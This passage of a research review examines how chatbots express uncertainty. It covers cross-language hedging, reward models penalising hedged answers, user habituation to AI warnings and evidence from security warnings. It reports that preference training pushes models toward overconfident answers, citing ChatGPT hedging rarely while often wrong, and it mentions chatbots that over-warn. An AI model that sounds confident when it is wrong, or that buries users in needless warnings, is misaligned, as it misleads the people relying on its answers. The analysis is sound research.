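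GPT-4o follows this custom. When the researchers prompted it to say how sure it was, about 59% of its Japanese expressions were hedges, compared with about 4% of its English ones. Rathi and colleagues argue that the additional hedging doesn't protect Japanese users, because they discount it. Their measure of risk multiplies how often people rely on confident answers by how often those answers are wrong:

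> English: 0.663 × 0.113 = 7.5%
>
> Japanese: 0.789 × 0.149 = 11.7%

However, this measure covers only confident answers. It doesn't account for how often the model gives them or how people use hedged answers, so it can't show which group relies on more wrong answers overall. The finding about interpretation is more useful for studies of traits. A prompt that adds the same number of hedges in English and Japanese may make English readers much more cautious than Japanese readers, so researchers need to measure readers' responses in each language.

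### How training can remove hedges

The usual training of chat models discourages hedges, even those that could help readers. In this training, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict how people will rate answers. If these raters tend to reject hedged answers, the reward model gives hedges low scores, and the chat model can raise its score by leaving them out.

Zhou and colleagues found signs of this at each stage. In the rated datasets, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. An open reward model trained on such data scored answers about capital cities an average of 4.03 when they were worded plainly, 0.82 when worded confidently and −1.86 when hedged. Raters did not especially favor confident language, so the bias was against expressions of doubt. Among GPT-3 models from different stages of training, the earlier ones wrote more hedges than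 expressions of certainty, while the one trained on human preferences did the opposite.

The figures on chosen and rejected texts are weak evidence by themselves, because raters may have rejected some hedged texts for being worse in other ways. The reward-model scores are more convincing because the researchers deliberately varied the expression of confidence. In the standard formula, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(score of A − score of B), with the same function σ as in DPO. For the average plain and hedged scores, this gives:

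> σ(4.03 − (−1.86)) = σ(5.89) = 0.997

A small difference in the ratings can thus go with a very strong penalty in the reward model, at least for short factual answers.

These results come from models from 2023 and earlier, but the bias has persisted. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested newer reward models by adding an expression of uncertainty to the start of an answer. All of them significantly preferred direct but incorrect answers, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge. A correction based on an internal direction for hedging reduced the bias, and the remaining preference for hedges was related to how uncertain the model really was.

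Users' ratings could reinforce the problem if developers train models on them. In the puzzle study, the group that saw only the original message rated the interaction smoothest, at 4.08 out of 5, although it couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. The group with well-placed hedges gave 3.29. Most of this gap came from the added descriptions, since the group with descriptions but no hedges gave 3.38. Still, training on these ratings would reward the least useful version.

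Training may produce a chatbot that seldom expresses uncertainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites a test in which ChatGPT answered incorrectly 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its responses. Even if a developer fine-tuned a model to hedge well, later training on ordinary preference ratings could remove the useful hedges along with the useless ones.

### Whether people learn to ignore AI warnings

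People can get better at using expressions of doubt with practice. Zhou and colleagues had new groups of 25 people play 50 rounds of the trivia game. Participants now saw complete answers and learned after each round whether their decision had been right. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. When the AI hedged all its wrong answers and none of its right ones, participants soon relied on confident answers 99% of the time and on hedged answers about 1% of the time.

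In another group, the AI hedged five right answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants made the correct decision in only 66% of the miscalibrated rounds, but this rose to 98% once the hedges became accurate. When the AI had instead given five wrong answers confidently, performance recovered only to 86%. Misplaced hedges therefore did less lasting harm than misplaced confidence. But the games were short and had few misplaced hedges, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants. Someone using a chatbot that always hedges too much would also never get the period of accurate hedging in which participants recovered.

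Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, also found that people learn to adjust for an AI's confidence signals through repeated experience. Their model has two main quantities: how much a person trusts the AI in general, and how strongly the person responds to its stated confidence. On this account, someone whose chatbot hedges every answer could learn to trust it more than its wording suggests and pay less attention to the hedges. This learning depends on finding out which answers were wrong, and a person who asks about paracetamol and comes to no harm may never know whether the advice was correct.

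Warnings in everyday use have had less visible effects. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude a browser extension that used a second language model to check each answer for problems such as overconfidence and invented facts. The extension only recorded the problems in the first week, and in the second it displayed a warning under the answer.

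The extension flagged about 44% of answers in the second week. Over both weeks, it flagged 69% of the chatbot's turns in conversations about physical health. Nearly all participants said the extension made them more aware of possible harms. Yet they asked for a source, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot in only 10.8% of their next messages after a visible warning, compared with 8.7% after a hidden one. The difference was not significant, but the researchers couldn't see whether people checked the answers elsewhere.

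The warnings also changed how some participants read the other answers. One wrote that the message "No issues detected" "makes me trust the information more", although the extension had made only a limited check. People may similarly treat the absence of a warning from a chatbot as a sign of safety.

The study doesn't show whether people got used to the warnings. Participants saw the warnings for only about a week, and Elangovan and colleagues didn't test whether attention declined over that time. Participants could also earn up to $40 extra for rating the warnings, which gave them a reason to keep looking. Thirteen participants did describe warnings as excessive, repetitive or distracting.

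In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) claims to have found evidence that users overlook familiar AI disclaimers. Todkar showed 52 survey participants short texts with a disclaimer at the top, a disclaimer at the end, or none. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much participants said it influenced them. For texts about AI, the average influence was 3.11 out of 5 with a banner at the top and 3.12 with no disclaimer. Todkar takes this as a sign that people ignore banners, but the measure is unreliable because participants reported being influenced by a disclaimer they never saw. The survey also didn't vary how often people saw the disclaimers. Some participants took the disclaimers as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more, which suggests that a warning can fail even when people notice it.

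No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether people stop noticing a chatbot's warnings as they see more of them. Such an experiment would have to vary how often the warnings appear and follow users long enough to compare their early and late responses.

### Evidence from computer security warnings

The evidence of habituation, a decline in response to something repeated, is better for warnings about unsafe websites and other security risks. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging experiment in which repeated exposure to security warnings reduced activity in the brain's visual processing centre. Attention recovered after a period without warnings, and changing the warnings' appearance also helped counter the decline.

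Users may respond differently to a chatbot's warnings, because the warnings are often part of the answer they want to read. If users do get used to them in the same way, a neurotic chatbot that warned about honey lozenges as often as about double doses of paracetamol would make its useful warnings easier to miss. Changing the wording each time might hold users' attention longer, but it wouldn't help them tell which warnings matter.
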